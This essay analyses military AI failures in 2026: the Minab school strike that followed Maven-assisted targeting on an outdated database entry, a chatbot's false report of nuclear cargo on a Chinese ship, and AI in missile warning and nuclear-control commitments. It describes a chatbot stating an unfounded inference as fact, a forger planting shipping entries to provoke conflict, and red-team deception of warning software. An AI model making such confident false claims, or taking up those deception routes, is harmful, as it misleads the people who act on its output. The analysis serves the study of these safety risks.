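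The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the strike came at around 10:45 on a Saturday morning. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were present. A Bloomberg account published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) says two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds, while Just Security says three missiles hit the compound.

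Bloomberg puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Minab prosecutor gave the most detailed count, a total of 156, in early April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) breaks it down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Other published totals range from 165 to 182. The prosecutor works for one side in the war, but he probably did not inflate his total, because it is lower than the 182 that Iranian state media gave.

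### How the old label survived

In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital tool. The tool had no link to MIDB, the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times but never changed its entry.

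The entry was correct when it was written, and nothing about it looked wrong in 2026. Adil Haque, a law professor quoted by Common Dreams, noted that the intelligence on many of the war's targets was more than ten years old.

The New York Times found that targeting officials had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. But the wall and the football field were visible by 2018, so images from about 2019 should have shown them. Either the images were older than reported, or they did show the changes and nobody understood them. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* supports the second explanation, reporting that officials failed to recognise subtle changes in the imagery.

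Anyone could have found the school without the analyst's note. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school had been online for years, with dozens of photos of the children. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings.

### What the Maven Smart System did

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The software company Palantir has since developed it into the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that combines more than 150 data inputs. A commander can identify a target and choose how to strike it from a single screen. The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's Claude model and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

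Maven processed the Minab site, still labelled as an IRGC facility, along with many others, and the site was among the recommended targets for the first day. There is no public evidence that the software chose to attack it without human approval, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that people made the final decisions on what to strike and when.

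The human check was weaker than it sounds. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff trusted Maven too much and expected it to catch outdated or contradictory intelligence. This is an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff relied on the software for a check it may never have performed. Reviewers who believe that software has already checked for outdated data have less reason to check for it themselves.

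A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality. They also said that users of such systems can come to expect things the contract does not promise.

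Semafor's sources blamed human analysts and the database, and Semafor argued that AI was unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can. This account explains well where the error came from, while Bloomberg's sources explain why nobody caught it before the missiles were launched, so the two accounts are compatible. Both rely on people who may want to blame the software or protect it from blame.

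After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a feature that rechecks the underlying intelligence, looks for anything that would disqualify a target, and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. Its value would depend on which data it can reach, since a review limited to MIDB would still have missed the 2019 note. Some targeting experts hope for automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, which might well have flagged the school. But an enemy could then try to protect a real base by listing it as a school, so people would still have to examine each flag.

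An automated check can also report high confidence when it is wrong. Air Force Times describes another targeting AI that was correct about 25% of the time in real conditions but rated its confidence at 90%. The general who disclosed this said the cause was training on the wrong data.

### A thousand targets in a day

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. Supporters of systems like Maven can fairly say that no staff could plan on that scale by hand in the time available, but the software speeds up compiling a target list much more than checking whether each entry is still accurate.

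If checking a target against recent images and a web search took one person an hour, a team of ten would need about two and a half working weeks to check a thousand targets, and one person would need about 25. Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one as the Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff by roughly 90% under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

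No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. The rules did not require such a review, and officials said it would only have been one more chance to notice the school. It is unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, another optional step, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

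The threshold for acting from the first section shows how strong the evidence should have been. Suppose that bombing a school is 1,000 times as bad as hitting a naval building a day late. The strike is justified only if the chance that the site is military exceeds 99.9%. If just 1% of old database entries are wrong, a site listed as military in an unchecked entry has a 99% chance of being military, which is too low. On a list of 1,000 such entries, about ten would be wrong.

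The enemy can move people and equipment once the bombing starts, so a strike delayed on the first day of a war may achieve less. But a day's delay would lower the threshold to 99% only if it were about a hundredth as bad as bombing a school, which is hard to believe of one building among a thousand. The planners could also have checked the targets before the war. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, said that "a rush to hit pre-planned targets just isn't the same thing" as choosing targets while under attack.

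### The unpublished inquiry and the UN finding

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry into the school strike. By 5 March, an initial military investigation had found that American forces were probably responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The full inquiry began that month, and officials told Bloomberg in September that it had been nearly complete for several months. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was still going on.

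Both chambers of Congress have drafted language to force the release of the Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The future of the annual defence bill containing these provisions was still uncertain in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), and the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report since the elections.

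Much of this account doesn't depend on the inquiry. Satellite images show how the site changed, and the school's website shows what it was. The claims about the 2019 note and the staff's trust in Maven come from what officials told reporters. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators still had to establish why the old information was used and who had failed to verify it. Until the inquiry's report is published, outsiders can't tell how much the reliance on AI mattered compared with the haste and the staff cuts.

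In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both at Minab and in a strike the same day at Lamerd that killed 22 people. The mission said that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". Its report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. In the mission's view, the old database entry doesn't excuse the strike, because the duty to verify is meant for cases where the records may be wrong.

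The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

### The Chinese ship

CNN made the ship incident public on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The incident took place in the Middle East that spring, during a war that Washington had justified partly by its vow to keep nuclear weapons from Iran. A report of nuclear components on a ship in the region was therefore alarming and easy to believe.

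The table follows CNN's account as it appears in Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* and Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*.

| What reportedly happened | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's manifest | Unnamed sources; CNN could not establish the real cargo |
| An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about this intelligence | Unnamed sources; the chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government one |
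| The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified nuclear weapon components | Unnamed sources, one of whom called the report "entirely false" |
| The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, then circulated it | Unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft took off | Four unnamed sources |
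| Officials examined the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation | Unnamed sources |

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP, whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Officials do not appear to have confirmed or denied the story, or opened an inquiry. The story is probably true in outline, because four people described a specific sequence of events. However, they may all have learned parts of it from the same internal account, which would make their agreement much weaker evidence.

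One of the four also said that the report "almost started a war". That overstates what happened. A boarding would have been a serious provocation, but it would have led to war only if China had answered with force, and both governments would still have had chances to stop. The incident is better evidence that aircraft can be launched because of a false report.

A closer look at the report shortly before the boarding stopped the operation. The safeguards worked, though late, if this check was routine before such missions, but they nearly failed if someone just happened to become suspicious. Either way, the officials had time because a ship takes hours or days to cross a sea. By contrast, the president in Blair's timetable has about seven minutes to respond to a missile attack.

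### How a guess can come to look like a finding

The analyst's second use of AI, to put the claim into the standard report format, may have done more harm than the first. Most readers know that a chatbot's answer can be wrong, but in the standard format the same claim looks like the work of an intelligence service. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating such reports as reliable.

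Rewriting an intelligence assessment can remove information about its sources. In an invented example, a ship's manifest lists "steel cylinders, 40". A chatbot finds that one of the companies involved also appears in an intercepted message about Iran, and answers that the cylinders could be centrifuge parts. The analyst asks for a formal report, and the new text reads, "The vessel is carrying centrifuge components." This sentence states a possibility as fact and mentions neither the manifest nor the intercepted message.

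Without the word "could", the report presents a possibility as a fact. The reader can no longer see that the manifest mentioned only steel cylinders, or that a chatbot supplied the link to centrifuges. If the report says it draws on both open and secret sources, the reader may think two sources confirm the claim, when neither does so alone. The text can be fluent and correctly formatted throughout, giving the reader no visible reason to question it.

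Bayes' rule shows how far a reader can go wrong by mistaking an unchecked claim for a checked finding. Suppose that one ship in a thousand on this route carries nuclear components, and that an odd manifest entry is five times as likely on such a ship as on any other. The entry then raises the probability that a ship carries them from 0.1% to about 0.5%. A reader who thinks the claim has been checked might consider it 1,000 times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false, and would then put the probability at about 50% from the same evidence.

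People presented ordinary source material as important intelligence long before chatbots. In 1984, for example, the KGB's London station turned a newspaper story into a top-priority cable. AI makes this quicker and the result more convincing, because one analyst can produce a polished report in minutes without a colleague having to read the original material.

### The Pentagon's January strategy

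The analyst's organisation had told its staff to use AI more. In January 2026, Hegseth announced an "Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy" and promised to "unleash experimentation" and "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". A memo on the strategy, quoted by Hindustan Times, called for giving the department's three million military and civilian staff direct access to leading American models at every classification level. It also covered projects to bring AI into battlefield management, intelligence and decision-making. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists agreements with several suppliers in the following months.

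The case for the strategy is speed. American forces collect more intelligence than people can read, and officials fear that China will make decisions faster if it adopts AI first. Wider access could also have helped at Minab, where an ordinary web search might have been enough.

Experts CNN interviewed worried about verification. Different parts of the government use different tools under different rules, with no single standard for checking the tools' output. A former senior official said that the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick", so a government chatbot may be no more accurate than a public one.

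A strategy that treats checks as barriers makes it more likely that a mistake will get through, and the cuts to civilian-protection staff had the same effect. But the strategy did not cause either error by itself. The Minab entry was already years out of date when Hegseth announced the strategy, and the analyst might have used a chatbot anyway.

### Two different errors

At Minab, the software used an old, false record, although correct information was available elsewhere. From what is publicly known, the original intelligence in the ship case may have been accurate, and the chatbot drew a false conclusion from it. The military trusted the old record because it was in the official database, and it trusted the chatbot's conclusion because it was in the official format.

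The obvious remedy for Minab is to connect more sources, so that a note in one system corrects an entry in another. This helps when two records describe the same thing and one is newer, but it is riskier when the software has to guess whether they are related, because a larger pool of data contains more coincidences. The ship error arose when a chatbot connected unrelated sources.

Officials may have caught the ship error and missed the school error because they seem to have checked more carefully when an action looked dangerous. Boarding a Chinese ship was a single, unusual act with an obvious risk of escalation, so it was likely to attract senior attention. The school was one entry on a list of more than a thousand, and the database listed it as a naval facility, so striking it looked routine.

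There is no public evidence that an enemy deceived anyone in either case. Iran had no need to hide the school, which advertised online. The ship incident suggests an easy method for a forger who wants the United States and China to clash. The forger could plant a suspicious entry in a shipping document, and a chatbot with access to secret intelligence might find the supporting evidence by itself.

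## Machine learning in missile warning and the technical safeguards proposed

The Pentagon is also bringing machine learning into missile warning. One project filters out false missile tracks, and another would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data into one assessment. Neither project covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but both could affect what warning officers see. The main technical difficulty is that there are no data from a real nuclear attack to train or test such software on.

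### Filtering out false tracks

Space Force staff follow more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, according to *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023). About 1,200 events are false for every real one, so only about five a month are real launches. More sensitive satellites add to the workload.

The defence company Northrop Grumman has developed software to reduce false tracks. It was trained on archived real and false tracks from the Space-Based Infrared System. It uses dozens of features of each new track, such as speed and altitude, to estimate whether the object is a missile. In a trial with more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* puts the reduction at 70%. Even an 80% cut would leave about 240 false tracks for each real launch.

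The trial is weaker evidence about missed launches. The Space Force did not say how many of the 100,000 tracks were real launches. At the usual ratio there would have been about 83, though the trial may have included a larger share. When a test finds no errors in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence), or 3.6% for 83 launches. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 launches without a miss, which is nearly 50 years' worth at the current rate.

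Accounts differ on whether operators would see every track. Sodders wrote that the software would reduce the false events presented to operators, which suggests that some tracks would never reach a screen. But John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, said in C4ISRNET's *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) that the system would still show operators the tracks it labeled doubtful. Stengel's version is safer, because operators can overrule a wrong label but can't review a track they never see. Automation bias could erase much of that advantage, though, if months of correct labels led operators to stop checking them.

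The Space Force expected to accept the software for operational use by early 2025 but does not appear to have announced that it did.

### Combining the sensors

The Space Force is also replacing the ground system that processes its satellite data. Space Operations Command announced that a warning squadron in Colorado had accepted the data-processing part of the new system, called FORGE, on 23 September 2025. According to Sodders, in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, FORGE will process all the data centrally and later add ground radars, so that operators can match an infrared detection with a radar track. The squadron responsible for the nation's round-the-clock warning should be using it by early 2027. Albon (2026) reports in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* that the Space Force has also retired the last two satellites from the series that began in the 1970s.

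In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, invited companies to propose a *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. The system would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports to identify objects, attribute events to particular actors and look for "predictive threat behaviors". It should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) links the interest in such tools to a shortage of interceptors, which forces operators to decide quickly where to use them.

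The plan leaves open how much people would decide. The software would produce alerts with confidence scores. An analyst could then assess each alert, a person could supervise the process, or other machines could act on the alerts automatically. The solicitation does not mention nuclear weapons, so it is not evidence of a plan to automate retaliation. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that at the Pentagon, bringing AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

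Russia and China are also updating their warning systems, and their new satellites will probably create a similar demand for automated analysis. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Either country could keep that commitment and still rely on machine learning to judge whether an attack is under way.

### What machine learning could improve

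In 1980, the American system already compared infrared signatures with those of earlier launches. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) suggests that machine learning could make this comparison more precise and combine it with other data. *Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization* (Ray, Conlon and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in which six Space Force satellite operators used a dashboard with a classifier, a filter for false data and a tool for comparing tracks with past ones. The operators and software together identified objects more accurately than the software alone. This result supports keeping people involved, but it doesn't show that the software made the operators more accurate.

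Agahi also hopes AI could recognise a faulty sensor from unusual readings. The Aerospace Corporation and Google are developing such a tool for satellites in general, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Aerospace, Google apply AI to satellite anomaly detection for LEO constellations*. It looks for unusual combinations of readings, which can reveal a fault before any single reading crosses a fixed limit.

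Such a tool would have missed the causes of the best-known false alarms, which were errors in NORAD's computers in 1979 and 1980, and probably real sunlight in 1983. A fault detector for nuclear warning would therefore have to monitor the computers and messages as well as the sensors.

The most attractive promise of machine learning is more time. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that faster analysis could give leaders longer to decide and to de-escalate. In Blair's timetable, a satellite detects the missiles after one minute and the warning teams report after four, so instant analysis could save three minutes at most. That would be a lot for a president who has about seven, but some of the saving would come from the time the teams spend checking the data. Faster software also cannot make the radars detect the missiles earlier, so the president might just spend longer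 waiting for confirmation.

### No attack to learn from

Software trained on past launches learns to recognise missiles, which is a different task from recognising an attack. A perfect classifier would have identified the Norwegian research rocket of 1995 as a rocket, but that would not have settled whether it was a threat. Whether a launch is a threat depends on its target and the political situation. For this judgement, Messmer argues that there is very little data from nuclear crises, and that data from peacetime or other kinds of crisis may be a poor guide to a nuclear crisis.

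Engineers can fill the gap with missile tests and simulations, and the Defense Innovation Unit favours bidders that can use synthetic data. But simulated attacks include only what their designers thought of. If the designers assume that an attack begins with hundreds of missiles from silos, the software may do badly against a few missiles from submarines. Testing it on more simulations with the same assumption would not reveal the problem.

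Software can also be very confident about things it has never encountered. Suppose a simple classifier has learned from aircraft and short-range missiles, none faster than 4 km per second. It uses only an object's speed, v, and calculates the probability that the object is a missile as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = 2 × (v − 3).

The formula gives an object moving at 3 km per second a 50% probability of being a missile, and one moving at 4 km per second an 88% probability. A dead rocket body falling out of orbit at 8 km per second gets 99.995%, although the training data included nothing like it, because the formula extends the trend that faster objects are more likely to be missiles. A real system would use many more features, but it can make the same kind of error. A rocket body falling out of orbit caused one of the threat assessment conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted.

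A change in how common launches are can also cause errors, even if the missiles look the same as before. Suppose a filter trained in peacetime correctly gives a certain kind of track a 1% chance of being a missile. If war makes launches 100 times as common and the number of false tracks stays the same, an identical track has about a 50% chance of being a missile. A filter that still uses the peacetime ratio of missiles to false tracks would discard it. Operators could update the ratio, but at the start of a nuclear war they would have to guess the new value.

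### Independent sensors

The oldest safeguard is to require confirmation from sensors that fail for different reasons. The table compares four rules, using the hypothetical sensor from the first section, which detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of 10,000 periods without an attack. The figures are illustrative and assume that the sensors are fully independent.

| Rule for reporting an attack | Attacks detected | False alarms | Attacks detected if an enemy blinds one sensor | False alarms if an enemy forges one sensor's alarm |
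|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99% | 1 in 10,000 | None | Certain |
| Either of two | 99.99% | 1 in 5,000 | 99% | Certain |
| Both of two | 98% | 1 in 100 million | None | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any two of three | 99.97% | About 1 in 33 million | 98% | 1 in 5,000 |

Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates accidental false alarms, but it lets an enemy block the warning by blinding one of them. If officers instead trust the remaining sensor whenever the other stops working, an enemy could cause a false alarm by blinding one sensor and deceiving the other. Officers could also treat the loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, but an accident can cause the same loss, as the fire at Serpukhov-15 did in 2001.

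A two-of-three rule is much better in theory, but the third sensor has to be independent. Another infrared satellite with the same software would share many of the first one's errors. As with the threshold for acting, a country whose forces would survive an attack can more safely adopt a strict rule.

Combining the data can weaken this safeguard, because a fault in a program that processes both the satellite and the radar data could make the two appear to agree. Central processing, as in FORGE, therefore makes it more important that officers can also see each sensor's data by a separate route. Officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command used such a route in November 1979.

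### Showing "flash" where the computer infers "launch"

An infrared satellite measures heat, and software infers that the heat came from a missile. In 1983 the panel in Petrov's bunker flashed "Start", Russian for "launch", presenting the inference as a fact. A more careful display would have shown five infrared flashes near an American missile base, with no radar data expected for several minutes. This would have reminded the officer that something else could cause a flash, and that the lack of radar tracks was not yet evidence either way.

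If the display shows only the measurement, an officer still has to interpret the flash. This takes time, and an inexperienced officer may do it worse than the software. If hundreds of flashes appeared over the missile fields, most officers would probably read them as launches whatever the label said. It therefore seems best to display both the measurement and the inference, clearly labelled. Everyone who relays the warning also has to preserve the distinction, because a president who hears only "five launches" won't know that the launches were inferred from flashes.

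### Abnormal inputs and withheld verdicts

A separate check can compare each input with the training data and flag anything too different. In the speed example, it would flag the rocket body because nothing in the training data moved faster than 4 km per second. It would also have flagged the erratic missile counts of June 1980.

A nuclear attack would be unlike anything in the records, so a strict check for unusual data would flag a real attack along with the errors. A looser check would let many errors through. A competent forger would also make false data look normal, and the realistic test scenario of November 1979 would probably have passed the check.

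Software can also estimate the probability that a track is a missile and give no verdict on doubtful cases. For example, it might report a missile only above 99%, dismiss a track only below 1%, and pass everything in between to a person. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. Engineers can check whether about nine in ten of the tracks rated at 90% turn out to be missiles, but they can't check the ratings for nuclear attacks. A classifier that rates the rocket body 99.995% likely to be a missile would still report it as one, so this safeguard needs the check for abnormal inputs as well.

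When a system withholds a verdict, it also leaves people with the hardest cases, and many of these may arrive at once in a crisis. Operators who rarely make such judgements may lose the skill, as with the Patriot. The Defense Innovation Unit requires confidence scores but not an option to withhold a verdict. That option would matter most where other machines act on the alerts.

### Records of origin and attempts to deceive the system

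The Defense Innovation Unit also requires a record of where the data came from. A good record would list the sensor, the time of measurement and every program that later changed the data. Officers could then see when three reports of a launch came from one satellite and should count as one piece of evidence. A digital signature on each measurement would let the receiver detect whether it was later altered.

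A signature shows who sent the data and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true. The Soviet satellite's false report of five launches in 1983 could have carried a valid signature. A signature also can't reveal an error made before the computer attached it, and the redundancy check that NORAD added after the 1980 alarms has the same limit. The planned system has to handle bursts of up to five gigabytes a minute, so nobody could read the full record during an alarm. Software would have to summarise it, and the summary could leave out a crucial detail.

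Red teams, groups that try to deceive a system before an enemy does, can find weaknesses that ordinary tests miss. They might forge messages, alter training data or imitate a missile's signature. They need to work on equipment separate from the live warning system, because in 1979 simulated attack data reached NORAD's live system and caused a false alarm. Engineers can then add the successful deceptions to the training data. Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that such training makes neural networks somewhat less vulnerable, but that no known method removes the vulnerability.

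A red team that fails to deceive the system has shown only that the methods it tried don't work. Its results also go out of date when the software is retrained. Stengel said that Northrop Grumman would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data, and the Defense Innovation Unit prefers systems with automated retraining. Each round of training can change how the software responds to old deceptions, so the red team would need to repeat its tests before the new version goes into service.

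### Predicting a launch before it happens

These safeguards all apply to missiles thought to be in flight. Military planners also want to stop missiles before launch, by cyber attack, sabotage or air strikes, and call this "left of launch". The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* warns that AI predictions could make such strikes more tempting. It traces the term to a 2014 memo from the heads of the US Army and Navy, and cites Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who argued that a later review of missile defence had turned the idea into a first-strike capability.

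Rhombus, a company that sells predictions, has a $200 million contract with the US Air Force. Its software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which about 25,000 (78%) were accurate. That accuracy rate is little evidence that the software could predict a nuclear attack, because a forecaster who had predicted "no nuclear attack" every day since 1945 would always have been right.

Suppose a system predicted 78% of planned attacks but also predicted an attack in 22% of the periods when none was planned. If the chance of an attack in a crisis period were one in a thousand, only about one in 280 predictions of attack would be correct. A pre-emptive strike based on such a prediction would almost certainly start a war when no attack had been planned.

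As with RYaN, predictions are harder to check than warnings, because no radar can show that a rival has no plan to launch. If the rival notices the surveillance and moves its missiles out of their bases for protection, the software may count the movement as another sign of attack. Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, considers the widespread use of AI to track other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing".

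The New Republic bases its warning on contracts, documents and officials' statements, and gives no example of an AI prediction that led to a strike on nuclear forces. Prediction can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials say their software once identified activity at Pakistani bases that India might have mistaken for nuclear preparations, and so helped to defuse a confrontation. This is the company's own account, but the use it describes is much safer than pre-emption, because a mistaken prediction does little harm if it leads only to a telephone call or a closer look with other sensors.

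## Rules on human control and fail-safe reviews

Technical safeguards protect people only once governments require them. So far, governments have mostly promised that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That promise rules out a machine that launches them by itself, but it does little to help a person who receives a false warning.

### What governments have promised

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a "human in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former official Chris McGuire recalled that a national commission on AI had recommended limits in 2021. He said that when he proposed a commitment that year, Pentagon staff found it odd that anyone would think one was needed. He thinks the sentence got into the review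 partly because the staff had more important issues to deal with. Britain and France adopted versions of it later in 2022.

A later administration can rewrite a posture review, but Strategic Command was still repeating the sentence in 2025. According to Vox, the command has been much less open about where its systems might already use AI. Congress also addressed the subject in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025.

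In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Pranay Vaddi, who had worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call this an agreement, but he counted it as a win because both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. McGuire added that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. Messmer suggests extending the commitment to all nuclear-armed states, or having each leader make a separate declaration if a joint one is too difficult.

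The UN General Assembly made the broadest demand on 1 December 2025. In *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), it demanded human "control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems would not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. The resolution is not legally binding.

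### Why the nuclear-armed states did not support the resolution

The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives the reasons several of these states offered.

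France, Britain and the United States objected that the resolution did not reflect AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. They had a point, since it mentions only benefits for disarmament, such as better verification. But the resolution does not ban AI from command systems, so a state could accept it and still use AI to process satellite data. RSIS suggests that the nuclear-armed states did not want even a non-binding resolution to create expectations about their conduct. That seems a better explanation of the objection, because all three countries had already promised human control in similar words.

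In its *Explanation of vote* on a separate resolution about military AI, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes the American vote on nuclear command as consistent with that position.

Pakistan thought the resolution too narrow, because AI could also create nuclear risks outside the command system. Russia argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first, but its reluctance to hold such talks makes this argument less persuasive. According to an opinion piece, NUS Asia Research Institute's *A nuclear war started by AI sounds like sci-fiction. It isn’t*, Russia had refused until January 2025 to discuss reducing any nuclear risk, including risk from AI, unless the talks also covered Ukraine.

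On 19 November 2026, Vladimir Putin joined Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in declaring that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Leaders who all believe this could still go to war over a false alarm, because each would think the other had already started it.

### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official announcements, which differ mainly in terminology. The White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese government uses "AI".

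By 11 November the US-China AI dialogue had produced mostly plans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

Bessent announced something more specific on 20 November, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, but his descriptions of it varied. He first said that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation" should start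 without a person. The second version would not cover many smaller decisions, such as whether an air-defence battery fires at a single track.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. This makes the agreement weaker than the 2024 commitment, which both governments published. The September announcements are in writing, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that they include no enforcement or verification. It recommends judging them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other, rather than as arms control.

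### How much of the warning these promises cover

The word "informing" in the American policy extends the promise from the president's decision to the information behind it, while the US-China commitment has no equivalent word.

| Commitment | What must stay under human control | Does it reach the warning? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2022 | Actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision | Yes, but AI may still help produce it |
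| Britain and France | Actions critical to "informing and executing" their own decisions | Yes, with the same latitude |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Nuclear command systems as a whole | Yes, without defining oversight |
| Trump and Xi, 2026, as Bessent described it | Military decisions, or major operations | Unclear |

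Even the American wording can be interpreted broadly. Suppose a satellite detects a flash of sunlight that could be mistaken for a missile. In one arrangement, an analyst studies the infrared data and decides whether to report a missile. In another, the analyst sees only an AI summary with a confidence score and presses a button to forward it. In a third, engineers approved the software last year, and its assessment goes directly to the president's briefer. An official could argue that all three have a human in the loop, but only the analyst who studies the infrared data is likely to recognize the sunlight.

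Herbert Lin, a scholar of security and technology, asked in his slides for a conference of the Pugwash movement what "in the loop" means if the president is "being informed only by screens driven by GPT" (*AI and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin 2025). He also asked whether the phrase covers the assessment of early-warning information or only the launch decision.

McGuire would limit AI's role in the decision to use nuclear weapons but allow it in early warning. He calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong because he expects AI to be very useful in detecting attacks. An absolute ban is reasonable for the decision to use the weapons, since nobody needs a machine to make it. But such a ban doesn't settle how good the evidence has to be when it reaches the president, so the use of AI in warning needs its own rules.

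### Whether a person would catch the error

In *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI systems could trigger a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information in a crisis. The systems need no authority to do this. For example, a president who receives forty AI-written assessments in seven minutes can formally make every decision but have no time to spot a wrong one among the assessments.

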